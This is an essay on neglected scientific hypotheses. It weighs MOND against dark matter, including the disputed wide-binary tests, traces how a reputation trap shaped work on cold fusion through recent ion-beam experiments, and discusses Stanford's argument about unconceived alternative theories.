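Dark matter could account for the rotation of galaxies, the speeds of galaxies in clusters and the stability of discs. It also helped explain how galaxies formed. The microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, is so smooth that ordinary matter alone seemed to have had too little time to clump into galaxies. Dark matter that did not interact with light could have started clumping earlier. Modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) accounted well for the motions inside galaxies, but in 1983 it offered no account of the early universe.

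Favoring a hypothesis because it fits established theories is a theoretical preference, but physicists had reasons for it. General relativity had passed every test, and dark matter did not require changing it. Milgrom's original formula was not relativistic, so nobody could use it to calculate how gravity bends light or how the universe expands. It also did not conserve momentum, a fault that he and Jacob Bekenstein fixed in 1984. Bekenstein did not publish a full relativistic version until 2004.

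Particle physicists had an interest in testing dark matter independently. If it consisted of a new kind of particle, they might detect it or make it in an accelerator, and their theories already offered several candidates. MOND gave them much less to do. The prospect of detecting a particle was both a good scientific reason to pursue dark matter and a career opportunity, and either would have led physicists to the same choice. Antoniou calls part of his account a "rational reconstruction". It shows that physicists could have made this choice for good reasons, but not how many did.

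Testability also seems the weakest of the three criteria, because MOND was testable too. Milgrom predicted in 1983 that faint, diffuse galaxies, where accelerations are low throughout, would depart from Newton's law even near their centres.

Antoniou's comparison with dark energy counts against the idea that physicists refuse to modify general relativity, since many are willing to consider it to explain the accelerating expansion of the universe. He thinks this is because neither approach to dark energy does clearly better on his criteria. But he also notes that apart from MOND and its extensions, nobody has seriously pursued a theory of gravity that would do without dark matter. Physicists may have had good reasons to prefer dark matter in 1983, but those reasons don't obviously justify leaving almost every such alternative undeveloped for four decades.

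### What each side has predicted since

Milgrom's prediction about diffuse galaxies was right. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (Cookson, Banik and colleagues, 2026) argues against MOND but credits it with "unparalleled predictive success" for the rotation of disc galaxies. The paper adds that MOND's relationship between visible matter and acceleration also holds in elliptical galaxies, and hundreds of thousands of light years out, where astronomers measure gravity by how it bends light. Dark matter can reproduce these results too, but only through a detailed account of how each galaxy and its halo formed, whereas in MOND they follow from one formula and one constant.

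Galaxy clusters are a serious problem for MOND. The theory reduces the amount of missing mass, but the matter observed in clusters is still only about half of what it requires to explain their gravity. Some of its supporters therefore propose that clusters also contain undetected matter, such as a heavy kind of neutrino or ordinary gas.

The Bullet Cluster, a pair of galaxy clusters that have passed through each other, makes the problem harder to avoid. Most of the ordinary matter in a cluster is hot gas. When these clusters collided, their gas slowed down while the galaxies carried on. In 2006 astronomers used the bending of light to map the mass and found most of it around the galaxies, away from the gas. This is where the mass would be if it were mostly dark matter that rarely collides with anything. A theory with only visible matter would most naturally predict the strongest gravity near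 the gas.

The microwave background is also evidence for dark matter. Before the universe was 400,000 years old, gravity pulled matter together while the pressure of light pushed it apart, which produced sound waves. Their traces appear as a series of peaks when cosmologists plot how strongly the radiation's temperature varies at different scales. Dark matter is affected by gravity but not by the pressure of light, so it changes the relative heights of the peaks. The American astronomer Stacy McGaugh assumed there was no dark matter and correctly predicted how low the second peak would be compared with the first, but the third turned out to be much higher than that assumption allows. In 2021 Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a relativistic version of MOND that fits the peaks, but it does so by adding a field that behaved much like dark matter in the early universe.

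MOND also has trouble in the solar system. If its formula changes gradually enough to fit galaxies, it predicts a slight disturbance in Saturn's orbit. Cookson and colleagues report that radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft shows no such disturbance. Together with the galaxy data, this contradicts the standard version of MOND, in which gravity itself changes, by 8.7 standard deviations. Versions that change how objects respond to forces may avoid this conflict.

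The main failure of the dark matter hypothesis is that nobody has detected a dark matter particle, in an accelerator or anywhere else. Searches have ruled out many candidates, but they would have found nothing if dark matter interacts with ordinary matter only through gravity.

According to Antoniou, the philosopher Michela Massimi finds that the standard model of cosmology, which includes dark matter, works best at large scales, that MOND works best in galaxies, and that each struggles to extend its success further. Antoniou adds that physicists came to accept dark matter because of precise measurements of the microwave background and observations of the Bullet Cluster, neither of which was available when they chose to pursue it.

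### Is MOND ad hoc?

The astrophysicist David Merritt and McGaugh think their colleagues undervalue MOND. Antoniou summarises its defenders' arguments: MOND has predicted what astronomers would find in galaxies, searches for dark matter particles have failed, and nothing could refute dark matter because astronomers can always add more wherever they need it.

The last argument is too strong. If the mass in the Bullet Cluster had turned out to be centred on the gas, that would have been strong evidence against dark matter. The argument is stronger for a single galaxy, where astronomers can adjust the halo to fit almost any rotation they measure.

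The philosophers Patrick Duerr and William Wolf reached the opposite verdict in 2023, concluding that theories like MOND are "severely ad hoc", by which they mean that such theories fit badly with the rest of what physicists know. Dark matter was also added to save a theory, but they think it fits much better.

The two sides are partly using different standards. In an older sense of the term, a hypothesis is ad hoc if it explains the facts that prompted it and predicts nothing else. MOND is not ad hoc in this sense because it predicted the behaviour of galaxies that nobody had yet measured. Duerr and Wolf's standard is good for deciding what to accept, because a theory that conflicts with well-tested knowledge is probably false. It is less useful for deciding what to pursue. Planck's idea that energy changes in jumps was worth pursuing even though it also fitted badly with the physics of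 its day.

### How to weigh gravity with two stars

MOND should apply to any system with a low enough acceleration, however small the system is. The Sun's gravity falls to *a*₀ at about 7,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and many pairs of stars orbit each other farther apart than this. There is far too little dark matter between two such stars to affect their orbits. If these "wide binaries" move faster than Newtonian gravity predicts, dark matter cannot be the explanation.

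MOND predicts only a small effect, because the pull of the rest of the galaxy, about 1.8*a*₀ near the Sun, limits how far the gravity between two nearby stars can depart from Newton's law. Their gravity should be about 1.4 times as strong as under Newton's law. Orbital speeds grow as the square root of this factor, so they should be about 18% higher.

Suppose two stars with a combined mass of two Suns are 10,000 astronomical units apart. In a circular orbit their relative speed would be about 420 m/s under Newton's law and 500 m/s under MOND. An orbit takes around 700,000 years, so astronomers see only an instant of it. They usually don't know its shape or exactly how it is tilted, and one pair says very little. They need many pairs, as well as several auxiliary assumptions:

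- The two stars are in orbit around each other, and not just passing or drifting apart.
- Neither star has a hidden companion, whose pull would add to its speed.
- The estimates of the stars' masses are right.
- The measured speeds are the stars' real speeds. A star's gravity reddens its light slightly and hot gas rising on its surface makes the light bluer, and either effect can look like motion.
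- The orbits have the mix of shapes that astronomers expect.

A group led by Xavier Hernandez proposed the test in 2012, but it needed very precise measurements of many stars. The European Space Agency's Gaia spacecraft provided them, especially in its third data release in 2022.

### Thirty-six pairs and two answers

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration*, selected 36 pairs of stars within about 490 light years. Gaia had measured how the stars move across the sky, and they added accurate line-of-sight speeds from ground-based telescopes. They compared measurements made years apart and took very sharp images of many of the stars to rule out hidden companions. They found gravity to be 1.60 times as strong as Newton's law predicts, with an uncertainty of about 0.2.

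Most of this result comes from two pairs that are moving faster than their escape speed under Newton's law. Without them, the boost falls to about 1.2, less than two standard deviations from no boost.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, analysed the same 36 pairs and got a boost of 1.00, with a range of 0.81 to 1.24. They treated the size of each orbit as a separate unknown and worked out how far apart the stars should appear on the sky. When they instead calculated the orbit directly from the apparent separation, as Chae's group had done, they got 1.56. They concluded that the anomaly came from that method.

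In October, Chae, Park and Yoon (2026) replied in *On the Proper 3D Modeling of Orbits in Wide Binary Gravity Tests* that the choice of method can't matter this much, because both versions use the same equations and Gaia measures the apparent separation extremely well. They wrote their own program with the size of the orbit as a separate unknown and got a boost of about 1.7. They then found what they call a "fatal error" in Saad and Ting's published code.

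To illustrate the alleged error, suppose a pair of stars is 100 parsecs (326 light years) away and Gaia's distance is accurate to 0.1%. The distance is then uncertain by 0.1 parsecs, or about 20,000 astronomical units, which makes it hard to tell how much farther away one star is than the other. But their separation across the sky is the angle between them multiplied by the distance, so it is also accurate to 0.1%, or 10 astronomical units for stars 10,000 units apart. According to Chae and his co-authors, Saad and Ting's paper correctly gives this error as 0.1%, but for most pairs their code uses an error based on the much larger uncertainty in distance. The measured separation could then have little effect on the code's results. When Chae and colleagues reran the code with errors of 5% or 1%, the two methods agreed much better.

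Saad and Ting tested their method on five artificial sets of stars that obey Newton's law, and recovered boosts between 0.69 and 1.10. They did not test it on stars with a boost of 1.6, so the test does not show that the method would have found one. If the code does what Chae and his co-authors describe, the figure of 1.00 is not good evidence for Newton's law.

Saad and Ting's doubts about the fastest pairs don't depend on the code. Analysed on their own, the pairs above the escape speed favour a boost of about 4, far more than MOND predicts. A hidden companion or an error of about 15% in the masses or distances could explain such speeds, or the stars might not be orbiting each other.

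### Are the fastest pairs really pairs?

Pasquini, Saglia and colleagues (2026) focused on this question in *Orbital Parameters for 64 Wide Binary Systems*. They studied 69 pairs, including one of the two that dominate Chae's result, and found possible Newtonian orbits for 64. The 27 of those with low accelerations have speeds 0.98 times what Newton's law predicts, with a range of 0.93 to 1.03. This corresponds to gravity 0.96 times as strong as Newton's law predicts.

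The five pairs left out had no possible Newtonian orbit. One is probably part of a young group of stars that is drifting apart, and the researchers think the other four are former binaries that passing stars or the galaxy's gravity have pulled apart. This may well be true, but excluding the pairs makes the test partly circular. A pair moving faster than its Newtonian escape speed is left out because it can't be in orbit under Newton's law, but it might be in orbit under MOND, and would then be some of the best evidence for that theory.

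A referee asked Pasquini's group to put two of the excluded pairs back, and doing so raised the boost in gravity from 0.96 to 1.37, almost exactly what MOND predicts. The group replied that a real change in the law would speed up every pair, not just two. A model that allowed for a few outliers fitted the data much better, and the remaining pairs were consistent with Newton. This is a good argument, but 29 pairs are too few to make it conclusive. The group cites an estimate that the test needs at least 180 pairs, and accepts that its sample cannot rule out modified gravity.

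Their speed measurements may also be more reliable than those of Chae's group. They corrected for the effects of gravity and rising gas on starlight, or used pairs of nearly identical stars, for which the effects cancel. These effects can change a measured speed by hundreds of metres per second, while the difference between Newton and MOND in the example above is only about 80. Chae's group left most of their pairs uncorrected and allowed for the effects by increasing the stated uncertainty.

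### Larger samples and hidden stars

Other researchers use only motion across the sky, which Gaia has measured for far more pairs. They divide the relative speed of the two stars in each pair by the speed Newton's law predicts for a circular orbit at their apparent separation. The typical ratio should be about the same for close and wide pairs if Newton is right, but about 20% higher for wide pairs if MOND is right.

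Cookson and colleagues found no increase. In their cleanest sample, Newton's law was up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. They also reviewed earlier tests and concluded that signs of MOND weakened as the methods became more careful.

Chae and Yoon (2026) replied in July with *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*. Only 61 of Cookson's pairs are far enough apart to show MOND's full effect. Chae and Yoon simulated stars that obey MOND and found that a sample of 61 would typically differ from Newton's prediction by only 1.7 standard deviations, and a sample of 483 by 4.7. They analysed 481 such pairs and found a boost with a significance of more than three standard deviations. When they split a similar sample into four smaller ones, two favoured MOND, one favoured Newton and one was mixed.

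They also object to a rule Cookson's group used to discard uncertain measurements. The uncertainty in the ratio tends to be larger for faster pairs, so the rule can remove more of them, especially among the distant pairs where MOND predicts extra speed. The two sides also disagree about what MOND predicts. More recent calculations of orbits under MOND give a smaller effect at intermediate separations than the formula Cookson's group used, so part of the 1,500 to 1 result may count against that formula rather than against MOND.

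The hardest disagreement is about hidden third stars. Chae and Yoon estimate how common they are from close pairs, where both theories predict the same speeds, and get about 3% for their nearby sample. Explaining the speeds of widely separated pairs without changing gravity would require about 41%, but that figure would make the predictions wrong for the close pairs. Their argument holds only if their model of hidden stars is also right for widely separated pairs. *Estimator forensics for the wide-binary gravity test* (2026) argues that hidden stars and the shapes of the orbits can together produce a false signal.

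| Analysis | Low-acceleration pairs | Strength of gravity (Newton = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, original analysis | 36 | 1.60 |
| The same, without the two fastest pairs | 34 | About 1.2 |
| Saad and Ting | 36 | 1.00 |
| Chae and colleagues, October reply | 36 | About 1.7 |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 27 | 0.96 |
| The same, with two excluded pairs put back | 29 | 1.37 |
| Cookson and colleagues | 61 | No increase found |
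| Chae and Yoon | 481 | 1.4 fits well, 1 does not |

The studies that measure motion in all three dimensions therefore depend heavily on how researchers treat two pairs of stars, and the larger study by Chae and Yoon depends on how they treat hidden stars. MOND's other difficulties are also a reason to be cautious about an anomaly of this size, but the Newtonian results are not strong enough to rule it out.

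All of these studies rely on Gaia's third data release. The fourth, due in December 2026, should give better distances and make hidden companions easier to find. *Estimator forensics* sets out its method of analysis in advance so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the result, which is sensible because a choice about two pairs can change the answer in this field.

### Neglect or defeat?

MOND has failed as a complete replacement for dark matter. It still needs unseen matter in galaxy clusters, and the version that fits the cosmic microwave background needs something that acts like dark matter. The standard version also conflicts with tracking data from the Cassini spacecraft. These measurements count against MOND regardless of what particle physicists wanted to be true.

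Neglect probably explains some of MOND's slow development. It took 21 years to get a full relativistic version and another 17 to get one that fits the microwave background. As with pilot-wave theory, so few people worked on MOND that it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to problems with the theory itself. The late arrival of the wide-binary test is easier to excuse. The test needed data from Gaia, a spacecraft that cost hundreds of millions of euros and that no agency would have built just to test MOND. Once those data were public, a few small groups could run the test cheaply.

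MOND is a weaker example of neglect than the broader idea that gravity differs from general relativity in some other way that removes the need for dark matter. If Gaia's new data show that nearby pairs of stars follow Newton's law, that would rule out the usual forms of MOND, which predict stronger gravity in those pairs. It would not test a law that departs from Newton's only at much larger distances, and hardly anyone is trying to work out what such a law would predict.

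## What happens to a hypothesis that it is embarrassing to study?

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had used an electric current to drive deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus, from heavy water into a palladium electrode. They reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain, along with neutrons and tritium, which are products of fusion.

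Within months of Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons's 1989 announcement of cold fusion, most physicists had decided that the two were wrong, and the subject had become embarrassing to work on. Pilot-wave theory and MOND also attracted few researchers, but for a mixture of reasons. Cold fusion is a clearer case of neglect caused by embarrassment, because scientists risked their reputations merely by taking it seriously.

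### Why physicists doubted it

Deuterium nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. They need hundreds of kiloelectronvolts (keV) to overcome this repulsion, but at room temperature they have about 0.00004 keV. Nuclei with too little energy to overcome the barrier can occasionally get through it by quantum tunneling. For two bare deuterium nuclei, the chance is roughly proportional to e^(−√(*E*_G/*E*)), where *E* is the energy of the collision and *E*_G is about 986 keV. This factor is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at 2.5 keV and 5 × 10⁻²⁸ at 0.25 keV. Electrons in a metal partly shield the nuclei from each other, but nobody knew how they could increase fusion enough to produce noticeable heat at room temperature.

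The missing neutrons were a separate problem. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron about half the time, and a proton and tritium the rest of the time. The average reaction releases about 3,650 keV, so one watt of heat requires 1.7 trillion reactions a second and should produce more than 800 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre from an unshielded cell would receive a fatal dose within about an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed, so any heat they measured did not come from ordinary fusion.

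Fleischmann and Pons did report gamma rays, which neutrons from the cell would produce in the surrounding water. Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* recounts that their signal was originally at about 2,500 keV, when it should have been at 2,200. After someone pointed this out at a seminar, the manuscript was changed to show it at 2,200. Scientists at MIT then showed that the signal was half as wide as it should have been and lacked another feature that gamma rays produce in the type of detector used. Fleischmann and Pons later published the full spectrum, with the signal back at about 2,500, and acknowledged the error.

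### What the failed replications showed

On 1 May 1989, physicists and chemists from Caltech criticised Fleischmann and Pons's claim at a meeting of the American Physical Society. One of them, Nathan Lewis, argued that hot spots in the cell could distort the temperature readings, that the palladium might be storing chemical energy and releasing it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had not run enough control experiments. Many other laboratories had tried the experiment and found nothing.

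Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that most of these attempts were not real replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy them. The three are advocates for the field, and call their history "partial" in both senses. But they rightly point out that MIT, in its well-known failed attempt, tested only one electrode, although Fleischmann and Pons had said that 10% to 20% of theirs gave excess heat. If 15% of electrodes work, a laboratory that tests one has an 85% chance of finding nothing. Testing 20 reduces that chance to 4%.

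This calculation assumes that each electrode has an independent chance of working. If success depends on some unknown detail of preparation, a laboratory could test hundreds of electrodes and find nothing. This is Duhem's problem of blame, and it protected cold fusion from refutation. Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's 1989 review, wrote that supporters could discount any negative result as an experiment "merely not working for unknown reasons".

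The department's panel concluded that the reports of heat were not convincing evidence of a useful energy source, and that fusion of this kind would contradict half a century of nuclear physics. It opposed special funding but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. At Ramsey's insistence, the panel also wrote that nobody had convincingly proved or disproved all the claims. In 2004 the department asked eighteen reviewers to reassess the evidence. A third of them were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were taking place, and nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed proposals.

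After fifteen years, two thirds of reviewers were still unconvinced, a poor record for such a large claim. But neither review recommended that scientists stop looking. The pressure to stop came from others, such as David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, who wondered in print in 1990 whether "unrestrained mockery, even a little unqualified vituperation" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

### How the trap works

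The philosopher Huw Price, one of the three authors of *Gatekeeping*, had described the effect of this mockery in a 2015 essay, which Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, reprints. He calls it a reputation trap. It works like this:

1. Scientists who take cold fusion seriously lose standing with their colleagues.
2. Scientists with good reputations therefore avoid it.
3. Favourable reports then come mostly from people whom other scientists already discount.
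4. Other scientists do not examine the reports.
5. Cold fusion therefore stays disreputable, and the next person to take it seriously also loses standing.

The neglect of an embarrassing hypothesis is hard to end because each person involved may be behaving sensibly. Suppose a physicist gives cold fusion a probability of 0.1%. A positive report from a careful laboratory might be 20 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't, which would raise the probability to about 2%. A report from someone who would probably have announced success anyway might be only 1.1 times as likely, which would raise it to 0.11%, too small a change to justify reading the report. But if careful laboratories avoid the subject, the physicist will see only reports of the weaker kind.

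Isolation also makes the work worse. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, wrote in 1994 that papers on the subject almost never appeared in refereed journals, so they missed the usual criticism. He added that the researchers felt under siege and seldom criticised each other, and that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions. This gave outsiders a better reason to ignore the field than they had at the start.

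Even a Nobel Prize did not fully protect a physicist who took up an embarrassing hypothesis. In August 1989 Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate and one of the creators of quantum electrodynamics, submitted a paper to *Physical Review Letters* proposing a hypothesis about cold fusion and experiments to test it. By his account, the reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions, and he resigned from the American Physical Society over what he called their contempt. If he described the reviews fairly, the reviewers held his hypothesis to the standard for accepting one, although he was only asking people to pursue it.

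In 2009 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. He expected to find nothing but came away thinking that the excess heat was real. After the broadcast, he said, a prominent professor called him angrily and refused to go through the data, because better physicists had already looked and found nothing.

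### How a trap differs from a sound policy

Scientists can't re-examine a failed idea every time someone reports that it worked, and Price accepts that reputation traps are often useful. The professor who called Duncan might say he just didn't want to waste his time.

Under a sound policy for handling unlikely claims, a scientist who checks one loses some time but not the respect of colleagues. In a reputation trap, checking the claim is itself discreditable, which gives scientists a reason to avoid it but is not evidence against it. A sound policy also leaves some way to reopen the question. Price complains that scientists dismiss new cold fusion experiments because the old ones failed, which is circular if the new experiments claim to have fixed what went wrong.

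Critics answer that cold fusion deserves its low probability. Laboratories around the world dropped other work to test it in 1989. It also requires nuclei both to get through the barrier far more often than theory allows and to release their energy without the usual radiation. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), the blog Why Evolution Is True's reply to Price's essay, says that the missing gamma rays are enough to put the claim in strong doubt.

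Price's own experience gives the critics some support. His 2015 essay relied heavily on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, and physicists who had ignored Rossi had missed nothing. Rossi's backers later refused to pay him an $89 million success fee, he sued them, and the two sides settled in 2017. Price writes that neither the evidence from the lawsuit nor a demonstration he attended inspired much confidence.

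Price also argues that, because the world badly needs clean energy, wrongly dismissing cold fusion would do far more harm than running a few wasted experiments. If success were worth $10 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify spending $10 million. But if the promised benefit were the only consideration, the same argument would justify funding a perpetual motion machine, since its inventor can promise just as much. The argument also needs a reason to think the probability is not far below one in a million, and an experiment that could settle the question.

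The critics are right that nobody should have accepted cold fusion on this evidence. But its low probability is a reason for scientists not to work on it themselves, not a justification for punishing a competent colleague who does.

### Google looks again

In 2015 Matthew Trevithick of Google began assembling a team to find out whether scientists had dismissed cold fusion too soon. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the company spent $10 million on about 30 researchers from institutions including the University of British Columbia, MIT, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They worked in secret, and even some members of the chemist Curtis Berlinguette's research group did not know about the project. They published their results in *Nature* in May 2019.

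| Earlier claim | What the team did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion can begin when palladium holds at least 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom | Tried several dozen times to load that much | They passed the threshold only twice |
| Some metal powders give off excess heat in hot hydrogen gas | Tested 420 samples of nickel powder in specially built calorimeters | No excess heat |
| Pulses of plasma that drive deuterium into palladium produce tritium | Ran similar experiments for weeks at a time | No extra tritium |

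The results for nickel and tritium are evidence against those claims. The palladium result is weaker evidence because the team rarely achieved the conditions the claim requires. Palladium normally holds about 0.7 hydrogen atoms per metal atom, and Berlinguette told Discover Magazine's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that a more heavily loaded system is too unstable to measure reliably. The team therefore concluded that scepticism was justified but that nobody had yet ruled out cold fusion.

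Messinger and colleagues object that these experiments weren't replications either, because the original recipes are still incomplete. The objection is fair, but it also counts against the claim, because after thirty years its supporters should be able to say what another laboratory has to do to replicate the original experiments.

The work had other uses. *Scientists revisit cold case fusion* (2019) reports that the project produced nine peer-reviewed papers. The team learned, for example, that hydrogen enters palladium nanoparticles at their corners rather than their faces, which may help chemists store more hydrogen.

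Later funding decisions are some of the best evidence for Price's account. In 2020, after a well-equipped team had reported a negative result, the European Union awarded two grants worth almost €10 million in total, and the description of one cited Google's involvement. The US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, ARPA-E, followed with about $10 million for eight projects. If only evidence about cold fusion had mattered, the negative result should have made funders less interested. Concern about the climate probably helped attract the money, but the hypothesis had also become more respectable, even though it was no more probable than before.

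### A 15% increase

Berlinguette's group kept working on palladium and in August 2025 reported a positive result in *Nature*. Their "Thunderbird Reactor" loads a piece of palladium with deuterium from two sides. On one side, a device turns deuterium gas into ions and accelerates them into the metal, where some fuse with deuterium already there. On the other, an electrochemical cell drives in more deuterium from heavy water.

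The researchers counted neutrons to measure the rate of fusion. With only the ions, the rate rose as deuterium built up in the palladium and then levelled off. When they switched on the cell, the rate rose by another 15% on average. According to UBC's chemistry department, one volt packed in as much deuterium as 800 atmospheres of pressure normally would.

This effect differs from the one Fleischmann and Pons claimed. They used only electrolysis, while here fast ions cause the fusion and electrolysis gives them more nuclei to hit. The collisions have energies of about 15 keV, almost 400,000 times the typical energy of a nucleus at room temperature. The reaction produces the expected neutrons, and nobody claims unexplained heat. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that the reactor produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy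 it consumes.

Mark Oliphant and Ernest Rutherford used this method of fusion in 1934, when they fired deuterium ions at deuterium in a solid target. The link with electrochemistry is new. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, Berlinguette calls it the first reproducible demonstration that loading a metal electrochemically can increase the rate of fusion. One would expect a modest increase from adding fuel, so explaining the result requires no new nuclear physics.

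### Fusion that stops falling

A later experiment is harder to explain. In *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues (2025) combined electrolysis with a much slower beam of deuterium ions, using palladium and titanium foils. The group included veterans of the Google project. ARPA-E paid for the work, and *Nature Communications* published it in July 2026.

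The amount of fusion fell as the collision energy was lowered from 6.5 keV, as theory predicts, but it stopped falling below 2.5 keV. At 0.25 keV it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei. This ratio is so large mainly because the predicted rate is so small. The tunnelling formula predicts that the chance of fusion falls by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁸ between 2.5 and 0.25 keV, so if the measured rate stays level, the ratio grows by the same factor. The measured rate is still far too low to produce useful energy.

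Foils that had received deuterium only from the beam also showed the effect, so electrolysis does not cause it. When the researchers ran the electrolysis without the beam, the proton signal fell to background levels. This control did not fully test the 1989 claim, because the researchers counted particles and did not measure heat, but the critics of Fleischmann and Pons would have predicted the result.

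The cause is unknown. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) suggests that electrons and defects in the metal may shield the nuclei from each other. In *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026), Czerski, Dubey and colleagues report similar plateaus and propose that each ion briefly heats a tiny track through the metal, where deuterium already present moves about and fuses. Their evidence is that, whatever the beam's energy, the protons have the energy expected if the fusing nuclei had been almost at rest. If they are right, slow nuclei in a metal fuse more often than physicists expected, which is closer to the idea behind cold fusion than anything in the *Nature* paper. But the tracks are extremely hot, and they would not form without a beam.

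It is hard to say how much sooner scientists would have learned this without the stigma. Physicists have spent decades using ion beams to study how metals shield nuclei, so part of the subject remained respectable. But ion beams and electrolysis were both available in 1989, and the experiments that combined them grew out of a project whose members hid what they were doing. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, told a workshop in October 1989 that it was too early to ask about practical uses. He wanted the research to continue as pure science, because a reaction rate that was small but much higher than the tunnelling formula allowed would be "a great discovery".

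## Can a scientific community tell when no serious rival is left?

Physicists could have worked on the pilot wave, MOND or cold fusion at any time after somebody proposed them, but they can't work on a theory that no one has thought of. Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that even our best theories probably have serious rivals that no one has thought of yet. The philosophers Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue nearly the opposite, that if scientists search for a long time and find no rival to a theory, their failure is evidence for it.

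### Stanford's new induction

Stanford's argument has three steps:

1. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory while failing to think of a radically different one that their own evidence supported just as well.
2. Nothing shows that today's scientists are better at thinking of such theories.
3. Therefore today's best theories probably have rivals of this kind too.

Stanford calls this a "new induction" because philosophers had already argued that our successful theories will probably turn out to be false, since past ones did. A common reply to the older argument is that our theories predict far more than past ones did, and much more precisely. That reply doesn't answer step 2, which is about scientists' imagination, not the quality of their theories.

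Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses theories of mechanics as an example. Aristotle thought that a moving body needs something to keep it moving. Descartes explained the orbits of the planets by whirlpools of matter, Newton by a force that acts across empty space, and Einstein by the curvature of spacetime. Stanford argues that the evidence available while each theory dominated also strongly supported the theories that later replaced it.

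The predictions of Newton's theory of gravity and Einstein's general relativity for a planet typically differ by a fraction of about (*v*/*c*)², where *v* is the planet's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The Earth moves at 30 km/s, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the difference is about one part in 100 million. Astronomers in 1750 could not have noticed it, so their measurements fitted general relativity about as well as they fitted Newton's theory.

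But a theory may need to do more than fit the measurements to be a serious rival. Sample (2015), in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, describes an objection by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, who points out that physicists gave up Newton's theory partly because new findings contradicted it. People in the eighteenth century may also have had good reasons to consider only Newton's mechanics. If so, their evidence as a whole did not support the two theories equally.

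Stanford replies that whatever kept earlier scientists from taking a theory seriously, our own assumptions probably limit us in a similar way. This saves his conclusion but also weakens it, because if a rival would look unreasonable by our present standards, we are not making a mistake when we prefer the theory we have, even though it may be false.

Stanford's main case, from biology, avoids some of this difficulty because so little time passed between the two theories. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body produces tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells and pass on the features of the part they came from. In 1875 Francis Galton proposed that children resemble their parents because both grew from the same stock of hereditary material, which parents hand down, and not because the parent's body shaped the child's. Galton's idea was an equally promising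 explanation of what Darwin wanted to explain, yet Darwin showed no sign of having considered and rejected it. Sample notes that Darwin may have had a blind spot that his colleagues did not share.

Galton's theory was an unconceived alternative until 1875. After that, anyone could have developed it, but it perplexed Darwin and his colleagues, who did not find it credible. More money and time can directly help scientists develop a neglected alternative, but someone must first think of an unconceived one. Studying neglected theories can help with this by leading people to new ideas, as Bohm's theory led Bell to his theorem.

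### Are modern communities better at searching?

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber challenged step 2 in 2008. They argued that individual scientists may be no more imaginative than Newton, but communities of scientists may have become better at finding alternatives. Godfrey-Smith thinks eliminative inference depends unusually heavily on a large enough community with the right incentives. Scientific communities are now far larger and better connected than in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

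Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, accepts that scientific communities have grown and improved, but says they would have to be dramatically better before anyone could assume they had missed nothing important. He also argues that three changes in the way scientists work have made them worse at finding radically new theories.

Science became a profession in the middle of the nineteenth century. Until then, most researchers lived on their own money, another job or a patron's support, and few patrons knew enough to dictate which theories a researcher should assume. A professional scientist's income depends on their colleagues' opinion of their work, so they have more to lose by pursuing an idea those colleagues consider misguided.

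After the Second World War, governments began to fund academic research mainly through grants for specific projects, which panels of other scientists help to select. Earlier professional scientists had to impress their colleagues with their results, but they could choose how to get them. Grant applicants have to convince the panel before they start. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved the large bubble chamber he built to detect particles. In a survey published in 1989, two thirds of applicants to the US National Science Foundation agreed that the agency was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research.

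The third change is the growth of "Big Science", in which large teams share expensive equipment and work under a senior scientist. Junior members mostly advance the senior scientist's programme, and a senior scientist who takes a risk on a strange theory puts the team's careers at risk too. In American medical research, the median age at which PhD holders first led a project funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. At Fermilab, one particle physics collaboration automatically listed all its 400 to 500 members as authors on every paper, so nobody got much credit for an original idea.

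These are good reasons to expect scientists to be cautious, and in 2009 the acting director of the NIH said that its system probably discourages "really transformative research". But none of this evidence measures how often scientists think of new theories. The ages come from medicine, and longer training could explain part of the rise. Theoretical physicists also need little equipment, and they have produced many theories of dark energy under this system. Stanford could answer that most of these keep the basic framework of modern physics, whereas he is worried about theories that would replace it.

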